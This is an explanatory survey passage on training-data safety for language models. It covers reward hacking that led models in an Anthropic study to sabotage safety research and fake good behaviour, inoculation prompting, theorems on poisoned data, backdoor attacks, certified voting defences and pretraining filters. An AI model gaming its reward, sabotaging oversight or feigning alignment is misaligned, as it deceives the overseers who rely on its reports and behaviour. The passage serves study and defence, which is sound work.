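Flawed training tasks are a more realistic source of accidents than artificial datasets of insecure code, since developers are unlikely to train a product on 6,000 bad answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and a program scores the result. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the model may make a program exit before any test has run.

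In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with loopholes that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*. Ordinary safety training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

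The most reliable mitigation was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes is acceptable. The models still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the method to train its Claude models. The method resembles the control in which users asked for insecure code, because permission removes the implication that the model is behaving badly.

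Independent tests of inoculation have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny reproduced both the effect and the cure in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and also found that repairing the loopholes prevented the problem. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tried. Dubiński and colleagues showed that the inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger, at least when a model is fine-tuned on example answers. That setup is simpler than Anthropic's. Training on the model's own answers, or on data that included its reasoning, reduced this problem but did not remove it.

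Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then gave answers that supported this view, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

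### What an accident leaves for developers to find

These results are evidence against full control in the sense of zero failures, and they didn't require an attacker. The prospects for repair are better than for planted backdoors. In its plain form, emergent misalignment affects so many subjects that a few dozen general questions will often reveal it, whereas finding a backdoor may require guessing its trigger. Examining the model's internals can give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

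This advantage shrinks as bad data is diluted, which it nearly always is in commercial training. But the developer of an accidentally contaminated model still has the training data, even without knowing which part caused the problem. Since the leftover behaviour tends to appear in prompts that resemble the bad examples, the developer can write test questions in the style of each data source and see whether the answers change. A test question about fishing would have exposed the problem in the recipe model. Such tests are less promising against an attacker who deliberately chooses a trigger that nobody will think to test.

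## A lower bound on learning when some data providers lie

Experiments like these test particular attacks on particular models, so they don't show whether a better training method could stop such attacks altogether. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi et al., revised 2023) argues that no method can make large models secure without a significant loss of accuracy. The argument combines observations about large models with a short theorem about averages.

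### Three features of large models

Developers of large models rely on text from people whom nobody has vetted. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and web pages another 27%, while books contributed 13% and Wikipedia 4%. Large models also have a huge number of parameters, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect better ones to need even more. They offer a rough argument from the human brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses. If only 1% of those are essential for conversation, a model would need about 10¹³ parameters to match it. (They concede that this is an oversimplification.)

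Disagreement among honest people matters most for the theorem, and collecting more text from each person doesn't remove it. Even people who agree can look different if each supplies only a little text. Suppose each of a person's m passages gives a noisy estimate of how to change the model's d parameters, with a typical error of σ in each parameter. The average of those estimates is then off by about σ√(d/m), which is 10,000σ for 10,000 passages and 10¹² parameters.

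### Why training reduces to estimating an average

At each training step, each provider contributes a gradient, a vector (a list of numbers) with one proposed change per parameter. The step follows the average of these gradients, so liars who can shift that average can steer the training.

It doesn't immediately follow that securing training is as hard as securing an average, since training might somehow be easier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer this with a very simple learning problem. Suppose that provider n's loss is the squared distance between the parameters θ and a vector xₙ calculated from that provider's data:

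Loss(θ) = ‖θ − x₁‖² + ‖θ − x₂‖² + … + ‖θ − x_N‖²

The θ that minimises this loss is the average of the vectors. A method that could learn securely from any data would therefore also estimate averages securely. This shows that some learning problems are as hard as averaging, but not that predicting text is one of them.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), covers a setting closer to practice, in which participants keep their own data and exchange only updates. It shows that learning in this setting is equivalent to approximately agreeing on an average, even for the irregular losses of neural networks. Let K be the largest difference between two honest participants' gradients for the same model. If f participants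 are malicious, h are honest and messages can arrive arbitrarily late, no method can guarantee to bring the honest participants' average gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, below about (2f/h)K.

### The proof

Suppose N providers each submit a vector, f of them lie, and every vector lies within a distance D of zero. The task is to estimate the mean of the N − f honest vectors without knowing who is honest. According to Theorem 2 of the *Impossible Safety* survey, no method can guarantee that

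(squared error) ≤ f²D² / (2(N − f)²)

A small example is enough to show the argument. Suppose ten providers each submit a number between −1 and 1, and two of them lie. Eight submit −1 and two submit +1. If the two who submitted +1 are the liars, the honest numbers are all −1 and their mean is −1. But those two could be honest, and two of the other eight could be lying. The honest numbers would then be six −1s and two +1s, with a mean of −0.5.

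The estimator receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so it must give the same answer. Since the two possible means are 0.5 apart, any answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. The ordinary average, −0.6, is off by 0.4 if the minority is lying and by 0.1 if it is honest. The median, −1, is right if the minority is lying and off by 0.5 if it is honest. The smallest worst-case error comes from answering −0.75, which is off by 0.25 in both worlds. Its squared error is 0.0625, twice the theorem's lower bound of 0.03125.

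The general proof replaces the numbers with vectors. Take any direction u of length 1, and let N − f providers submit −Du while the other f submit +Du. If the minority is lying, the honest mean is −Du. If the minority is honest and f members of the majority are lying, the honest mean is

−Du + (2f/(N − f))Du

The two means are 2fD/(N − f) apart, so any estimate is at least fD/(N − f) away from one of them. Squaring that distance gives f²D²/(N − f)², again twice the limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, for this reason, their bound can be nearly doubled.

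More data doesn't help. Each honest provider in the example already reports an exact value, and the gap between the two worlds would be the same with a million providers and 200,000 liars. Knowing that honest people agree would help, because the second world would then be impossible and the estimator could safely use the majority's value. The honest vectors would all lie close together, so D would be small in the formula and the bound would shrink.

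This is also the simplest form of the trade-off between accuracy and security. A developer who ignores unusual contributions gets the right answer if the contributors are lying, but a worse one if they honestly hold a minority view.

### How large the unavoidable error is

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one malicious user in a thousand and a model with 10¹² parameters. They assume that D grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as it would if each entry of a provider's vector were about 1 in size. D is then about a million and f/(N − f) about one thousandth, so the unavoidable distance is about 1,000 and the squared error about 10⁶.

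A squared error of a million is large mainly because it adds up small errors over a trillion parameters. It corresponds to a distance of 1,000, which is only 0.1% of the radius D, the same as the share of liars. If the error were spread evenly, each parameter would be off by about 0.001, on a scale where typical values are about 1.

The theorem doesn't address whether a shift of 0.1% would make a model behave harmfully. Small shifts can matter a great deal. In the 250-document experiment, the backdoor worked even in the largest model, where the poison was less than two millionths of the training text. But a shift of the same size could just as well change something harmless, such as which tennis player a chatbot prefers. The theorem rules out a guarantee of near-perfect accuracy in estimating the honest mean, but not other guarantees, such as a certificate that a given number of poisoned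 samples cannot change a particular prediction.

The bound also covers the worst possible pattern of disagreement, in which honest providers sit at opposite ends of a single line. If a trillion entries instead varied independently by about 1, honest providers would typically differ by about 1 along any given direction, not by a million. Some averaging rules benefit from this because their squared error is at most a constant times the honest vectors' largest variance in any one direction. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyses such rules. The one it studies most closely searches for the most consistent subset of providers, which would be far too slow for a large crowd if a program had to compare every subset. Real disagreements may also be concentrated along a few lines, as political ones often are. The figure of 10⁶ is therefore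 a worst case for an assumed D, and nobody has shown that real text comes close to it.

### From false data to false gradients

In the theorem, liars can submit any vector. But an outside contributor to a language model submits text, and the developer's computers turn it into a gradient. Liars who can submit only text might have less freedom.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that limiting attackers to false data instead of false gradients makes little difference in some systems. ("Byzantine" participants may behave in any way at all.) In these systems, each user has a personal model, and a penalty keeps the personal models close to a shared one. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge over time, then some false dataset can bring it as close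 to that target as the attacker wants. This is possible because anyone who supplies enough data gets the personal model that the data implies, so the attacker can obtain whatever personal model pulls the shared one towards the target.

The proof requires a constant step size and a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley where every downhill path leads to the bottom. Farhadkhani and colleagues verified the condition about personal models for linear regression and for logistic regression, a standard classification method. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the result doesn't carry over to large language models.

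Even for convex losses, false gradients can do more damage than false data. Boudou and colleagues measured how much changing one honest example can alter the trained model's loss. This sensitivity limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. When f of n participants poison their data, the sensitivity grows by an amount on the order of f/(n − f). When at least a third of participants can send arbitrary gradients, it grows by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). With 40% of participants malicious, these expressions come to about 0.67 and 1.41, leaving aside unknown constants. The difference arises because someone who sends gradients can react to what the others send, while a poisoner must choose a dataset in advance. In the neural network experiments in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), poisoned data was less effective overall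 than false gradients but could do just as much damage, even making a model useless.

This limitation weakens the theorem less than it might seem to, because the proof only needs liars to imitate honest dissenters, and they can do that by submitting the data a dissenter would submit. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for attackers who can change only the labels on their data. Its proof constructs two situations that the learning algorithm cannot distinguish, with honest participants holding different labels in each. The step from averaging vectors to training a language model is still less certain.

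### Later fixes and the call for a moratorium

Developers can respond to contaminated data by fine-tuning a model on better data before release and correcting faults as users report them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that fine-tuning reduces harm, but they count it among "alchemical fixes", which seem to work although nobody understands why or knows when they will fail. They cite a study suggesting that a model can behave well in most settings and still produce disinformation in response to an unexpected prompt.

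They also argue that fixes don't carry over well to similar cases. After press coverage in 2018, developers corrected the way a translation system handled gender-neutral Turkish pronouns, but a similar fault turned up in Hungarian in 2021. Testing one phrase can likewise miss a fault that appears with a similar phrase. YouTube searches for "climate change" led to scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" led to largely unscientific ones.

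The theorem doesn't cover a second stage of training on carefully chosen data. If a small team of trusted staff writes the fine-tuning examples to shared guidelines, there may be no liars and little disagreement, in which case the bound for that stage is close to zero. But they are fine-tuning a model that has already learned from the crowd. In the insecure-code experiments, some misalignment survived later training on good chat data, which supports the pessimists.

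El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that developers should stop deploying and selling large AI models at scale. Their proposed moratorium applies to both public and private bodies, and to any model with very many parameters that learns mostly from varied data produced by ordinary users. They also want regulators to presume that such models are illegal until the developer shows otherwise, as they say regulators already do for aircraft and medicines.

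The theorem alone can't justify a moratorium, because it contains no estimate of harm. The case for one also depends on the survey's evidence about disinformation and recommendation systems, and on a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. The survey's research proposals follow more directly from the mathematics. One is to give every person a single verifiable digital identity, so that an attacker can't pose as thousands of providers. This would reduce f, and could matter a good deal, since Facebook reported removing about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

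### More parameters can help the attacker

The theorem applies to every method of estimating an average, but it doesn't show that a liar can choose the final model. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a stronger result for two defences. The clipped mean shortens any gradient above a set length before averaging, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Without such a defence, a single poisoned example can make linear or logistic regression learn any model the attacker wants.

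Hoang shows that with H honest examples and P poisoned ones, both defences can fail completely once the number of parameters, d, reaches 169H²/P². Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so honest examples push the model in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancel out, while the poisoned examples can be chosen so that their effects add up. Each poisoned example can then have about as much effect as √d honest ones. If about 1% of the data is poisoned, H/P is roughly 100 and the threshold is 1.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

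The assumptions limit what this figure means for real systems. The proof covers only linear and logistic regression. It assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of text, and that the attacker fully controls the poisoned inputs. An attacker who can change only the labels is about √d times less harmful. The theorem also requires at least 6,272 × d × ln d honest examples, or about 150 billion for 1.7 million parameters. It shows that training would stay at the attacker's chosen model if it got there, but doesn't show that training would reach that model.

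For models with many parameters relative to their data, Hoang gives a variant in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the square root of the number of honest ones, so the poisoned share can shrink as the dataset grows. The share needed also shrank in the 250-document experiment, where the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew at all, but the attacker's aim there was far more modest than choosing every parameter.

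A model with fewer parameters gives attackers fewer directions to exploit but is less able to fit the honest data. Hoang observed this trade-off in experiments on artificial data and on small images of handwritten digits and clothing.

### Attacks on a single prediction

An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as whether a filter lets a particular message through. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, worked out the lowest error that any learner can guarantee in that case. Their attacker sees the whole training set and the test example, and can then alter a share η of the training examples. The answer depends on the learner's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that the available models can label in every possible way. (Here d is a measure of flexibility, not a count of parameters.)

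Earlier researchers had proved that if some available model makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable error is on the order of dη. Chornomaz and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that the error above that of the best available model is on the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, these come to 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. Poisoning is therefore much more damaging when even the best model makes mistakes, which is always the case when honest people give different answers to the same question.

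In the simplest case, a learner sees many past tosses of a coin and predicts the next one, while an attacker who knows the next result can alter a few of the past tosses. Suppose the coin is fair, there are 10,000 past tosses, and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who can alter a little over 1% of the tosses can nearly always reverse the majority and make the prediction wrong. Without the attacker, the learner would be wrong only half the time.

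Every deterministic learner has this weakness. A randomised learner can protect itself by making its chance of predicting heads rise smoothly as heads become more common, so that the attacker can shift that chance only slightly. This adds some error when nobody is attacking, and the best balance between that added error and the attacker's influence gives an excess error of about √η for a single coin.

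The result also guarantees that, for a simple class of models and a small η, a randomised learner keeps the excess error low for any distribution of data, even if the attacker can see its random choices in advance. For flexible models, this guarantee is uninformative. With η = 0.1%, the bound reaches its maximum once d is about 1,000, far below the VC dimension of a large neural network. Such a network won't necessarily fail, since the lower bound applies to specially constructed distributions that may look nothing like real data. But collecting more data doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any learner, some fixed distribution forces an excess error of this order at infinitely many training set sizes.

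### A claimed trade-off between safety and accuracy

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, claims that defences against backdoors face an "unavoidable" trade-off. He analyses kernel ridge regression, which bases each prediction on how similar the new input is to the training examples, and treats it as an exact model of very wide neural networks. For the attack, he assumes that the poisoned examples are nearly identical and dominate the model's response to the trigger. The defence penalises how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly.

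He proves that a stronger penalty always makes the model less flexible and worsens its fit to the training data. But the training data includes the poisoned examples, which the defender wants the model to fit badly, and a less flexible model sometimes predicts new data better. The proof also covers only this penalty, so it doesn't support his broader conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without making a model less expressive.

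His experiments do show a loss of accuracy. The table gives results for a small image classifier with 2% of its training data poisoned. Each cell lists the accuracy on clean images, then the attack's success rate.

| Passes through the data | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 79.2% / 72.0% | 75.2% / 6.6% |
| 450 | 84.2% / 88.2% | 82.3% / 82.0% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

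After 90 passes, the strong penalty almost stopped the attack, but accuracy was nearly six percentage points lower than with the weak penalty. Longer training recovered about four of those points, but the attack's success rate rose to 70.7%. The medium penalty had given almost the same accuracy and vulnerability after 90 passes, so the extra training helped the defender very little. Granziol nevertheless concludes that longer training, combined with the penalty and with randomly altered copies of the training images, can produce models that are both highly accurate and robust. At least for this defence, the figures fit his claim of a trade-off much better than they fit this conclusion.

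## Splitting the data and voting, a defence with a proof

Lower bounds on estimating an average do not rule out narrower guarantees, such as certificates for single predictions. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to get these certificates for image classifiers, including deep neural networks. Their method trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, so one poisoned sample can corrupt only one model's vote.

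### From one bad sample to one changed vote

The developer first chooses a number of parts, k, and a fixed rule that assigns each training sample to one part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the part number. The rule must depend only on the sample itself. If it used the sample's position in a list, an attacker who added one image at the top would move every later image to a different part, and every model could change.

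The developer then trains one model on each part. Each model must depend only on its own part, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples before training and fix the random seed. To classify a new image, all k models vote and the most common label wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

When an attacker inserts a poisoned sample, it goes into one part. The other parts don't change, so their models and votes don't change either. The model trained on the poisoned part might give any answer, but it has only one vote. Deleting a sample also affects only one part. Altering a sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may belong in a different part, so it can change two votes.

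### The certificate

Suppose label A wins with n_A votes and its closest rival, B, gets n_B. Switching one vote from A to B narrows the lead by two, so after r switches the lead is still at least n_A − n_B − 2r. The largest number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the result is therefore

r = (n_A − n_B − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to B and 0 if it would go to A. With 1,000 models split 700 to 300, 199 switched votes leave A ahead by 501 to 499. One more produces a tie, so the certificate is 199 or 200, depending on the tie rule.

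The developer can calculate this without clean data, because the votes come from models trained on the data as it is, poison included. If that data differs from the clean version by no more than 199 insertions and deletions, training on the clean version would have produced the same answer.

This certificate doesn't cover 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the pretraining experiment. If each document landed in a different part and switched a vote from A to B, B would win by 550 to 450. A would need at least 751 votes for the certificate to cover 250 documents under either tie rule.

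An attack that exceeds the certificate may still fail. If 250 poisoned documents were spread across 1,000 parts, most models would receive none and very few would receive more than one or two. In the pretraining experiment, even 100 documents were too few to poison a model. If a model trained on a single part also needed 100 to 250, the attacker would have to place that many in each of about 200 parts, for a total of 20,000 to 50,000 documents. That is only an estimate for one kind of attack. The proof covers the case where a single sample is enough to control a model, because that might be true of some other attack.

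The larger obstacle is that splitting the data would ruin a large language model. If a developer cut the biggest dataset in that experiment into 1,000 parts, each would have 260 million tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough to train a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the original.

### What the certificates cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image sets: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (about 39,000 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

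| Image set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting works well for digits. With 3,000 parts, each model learns from about 20 images and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Voting loses much more accuracy on photographs. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 routinely exceed 90% accuracy, while the vote among 50 models reaches 70%. Its median certificate is nine images, only 0.018% of the training set.

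No certificate can exceed half the number of models, so larger certificates require splitting the data into more parts, which leaves each model with less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, moving from 50 to 250 parts lowered the median certificate because the models became less accurate and agreed less often. But it helped against larger attacks. At 20 poisoned samples, 250 parts certified 34% of test images, compared with 19% for 50 parts, according to Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*.

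It is much easier to protect against an attacker who can change only the labels, because every model can learn from all the images and only the labels need splitting. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi got 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

Finite Aggregation, proposed by Wang and colleagues, improves on the original method by using each sample more than once, which gives somewhat larger certificates. It cuts the data into k × d small parts and gives each part to d of k × d models. Each model still learns from about 1/k of the data, and each sample still reaches 1/k of the models. The certificates are larger because the calculation uses which models a sample can affect, whereas the original method must assume that every poisoned sample reaches a model that was voting for the winner. For example, if a sample reaches ten models, seven might vote for the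 winner, two for the runner-up and one for something else. Corrupting all ten then reduces the lead by 15 votes, not 20, because switching the seven removes 14, switching the one removes 1, and the other two were already voting for the runner-up.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified against ten poisoned samples from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gain across the three image sets was 4.8 percentage points. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, but the best results required 32 times as many models, or 1,600 instead of 50 for this CIFAR-10 result.

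Some certificates don't require an ensemble. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep a single model and its usual training method, and calculate limits on how far poisoned data could have moved the parameters. These limits overestimate the range of possible models by design, so the certificate is valid but may understate the model's true resistance.

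### The certificates of 2017

Earlier certificates limited a model's average error but did not protect any particular prediction. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied defenders who discard outliers and then train a linear classifier. For a given amount of poisoned data, their algorithm calculates an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack can do, and also produces an attack that often comes close to that limit.

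In two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the certified limits on error were 7% and 10% when the attacker added poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data. These limits assumed a defender who knew the true centre of each class, which no real defender does. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error on digits from 1% to 40%.

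Text was harder to protect even with the true centres. On a set of 25,000 IMDB reviews labelled by sentiment, adding 3% poisoned data (750 reviews) raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to sentiment, so the attacker had many ways to write harmful reviews that were not outliers. Calculating these limits also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend them for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing how a deployed system will perform.

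### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Digits get larger certificates than photographs mainly because a model can learn them from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that this is a general rule. Let n be the number of clean samples that even the best learner needs to reliably predict the right label for a given input. The paper conjectures that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned samples in a training set of size N. The rough reason is that if N/n samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain one poisoned sample on average.

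Suppose a developer has a million samples. Ignoring constant factors, the conjecture allows about 10,000 poisoned samples if the task can be learned from 100 clean ones, but only about ten if it takes 100,000. Voting is similar. Splitting the data into parts of 100 samples produces 10,000 models, whose vote can be certified against up to 5,000 poisoned samples. Parts of 100,000 produce ten models and a certificate against at most five. If the task takes the whole dataset, there is only one model, and voting can't certify any robustness. Pretraining a large language model is close to this last case.

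Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and must learn which of k labels belongs to each. In the other, it must memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. The learner needs on the order of k clean samples for the first task and m for the second, and poisoning a share of about 1/k or 1/m, respectively, defeats every learner that treats the labels equally. They also analyse classes that form round Gaussian clouds, but their stated results for that case give only a minimum for n. These results fit the conjecture but don't quite prove it. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) credits them with rigorous proofs for the two simple tasks.

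For other tasks the rule is a conjecture, and noisy labels are a reason to doubt it. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 clean tosses to have a 90% chance of identifying the more likely side, so for a million tosses N/n is about 240. But heads would lead by about 20,000, and a simple count would still be right after an attacker had added almost that many tails. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic when each sample carries little information.

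If the conjecture holds for a task and the models learn as efficiently as possible, voting is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor. Getting larger certificates then requires models that need less data to learn the task. Wang and colleagues changed only how they trained on randomly altered copies of the images, and this roughly doubled the size of attack that voting could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

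### Certificates for generated text

A pretrained language model can learn a new task from few examples, which makes it practical to split the fine-tuning data. But generated text is harder to certify than a label, because each token depends on the ones before it and the number of possible answers is enormous. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two properties. An answer is stable if poisoning cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if poisoning cannot turn it into a specified harmful answer.

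Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 1,000 models vote on the next word after "mix the bleach with", and 520 choose "water", 480 choose "plenty" and none choose "ammonia". Switching 20 votes could produce a tie between the two harmless words, so the stability certificate is only 19 or 20. But for "ammonia" to win, the attacker must switch at least 334 votes to it, leaving the other two words with 333 each, so the validity certificate is 333.

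Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that calls software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to replace the tool call with a different valid one. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

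Longer answers got much weaker guarantees. When the team split human preference data into 20 parts, plain voting guaranteed the stability of about six tokens on average against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine. The validity guarantees covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example, and eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned examples.

Voting may protect a model well beyond what the proof covers. Ghitu and Wicker also manipulated 10% of the preference data, far more than any of their certificates cover. In the case where a single model did worst, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. This is evidence about one published attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

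These certificates cover only the data that the developer split. The 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

### Answers that are certified and wrong

A certificate guarantees that a limited amount of poison has not changed the answer, but the answer from clean data may have been wrong. In the tool-calling test, about a third of the calls were wrong even though nobody had poisoned the data. If the accidental link between yellow stickers and speed limits appears throughout a set of traffic photographs, most of the parts will contain it, and the models may agree almost unanimously on the wrong label, which would then have a very large certificate. Voting therefore offers little protection against accidental contamination that is common in the data.

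The guarantee also depends on how many samples attackers contributed, which the developer can't work out from the votes. A certificate of 199 is useful only if the developer has good reason to think attackers contributed no more than 199 samples. That limit is plausible for a hospital's own records, but much less so for web pages, where one person can post thousands of comments.

Each certificate applies to one exact input, so a large certificate for a photograph doesn't cover the same photograph with a trigger added. The developer can calculate a new certificate when the altered photograph arrives. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting protects against backdoors in this way as long as the trigger wouldn't also fool models trained on clean data.

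Text that a chatbot retrieves while answering needs separate protection. *RAGSentinel* (2026) offers a certified filter for retrieved documents, but its guarantee holds only if most of them are genuine. An attacker might be able to supply most of the documents on an obscure subject with few other sources.

Operators can still use certificates to decide which answers need checking. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an assistant about to transfer money for a client. If the account number has a very small certificate, the assistant can highlight it for an employee to check before the payment goes out.

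## Filtering training data and what filters miss

A certificate limits the harm that bad samples can do once they are in the training set. A filter is meant to keep them out, which takes less compute because it doesn't require training hundreds of models. Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Its detection rate is the share of bad items it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good items it wrongly flags.

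Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset must then supply 25,000. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, about 0.13% per page, the attacker would have to post on about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. That would be a serious obstacle unless the attacker can rewrite the documents so that the filter misses more of them.

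False alarms matter less in pretraining than in training on small datasets. If the largest dataset in the 250-document experiment held 260 million documents, a 1% false-alarm rate would discard 2.6 million good ones, which the developer could probably replace with similar text. A hospital with a few thousand patient records can do without far fewer of them.

### Kinds of filter

The simplest filters search for listed words or patterns. They use little enough computation to run on every document, but a word list can't distinguish a medical textbook from a recipe for poison. A variant compares how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted collection.

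Outlier detection, which doesn't require a list, converts each sample into a vector that represents its features, then flags samples that lie far from the rest or form a small cluster of their own. Attackers can try to evade it with poisoned samples that look typical, like the film reviews in the experiment by Steinhardt and colleagues.

A language model can also act as a judge, grading each document against written instructions. It can recognise an insecure program or a slanted argument that contains no suspicious words. But reading a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so a judge as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the training computation. Developers can reduce this by using a smaller judge, or by giving it only documents that a word list has flagged. A judge can also miss harm that is spread across innocent-looking documents.

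The fourth kind of check uses provenance records, which show who or what produced the data, when, and what has happened to it since. It does not examine the data's content.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

Some of the best evidence that filtering works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The paper extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them, which covered 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

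Their stronger filter removed every suspect document. The weaker one did the same in the main stage of pretraining, but in the final stage it passed suspects to a small language model trained to tell dangerous material from ordinary biology. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%, and took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed text so that the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

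The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous material when they had to score each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the main alternative safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

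The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it would if the model could search the web. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Technical knowledge is unusually well suited to filtering because it has a recognisable vocabulary, appears in a small share of documents, and is hard for a model to infer without having read it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, are harder to filter because a model can learn them from almost any part of its training data. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

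### Removing talk about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on one such tendency. They asked whether models behave worse because their training data contains so many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power. This would be contamination without an attacker. They also used 6.9-billion-parameter models and 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, with the unfiltered pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline.

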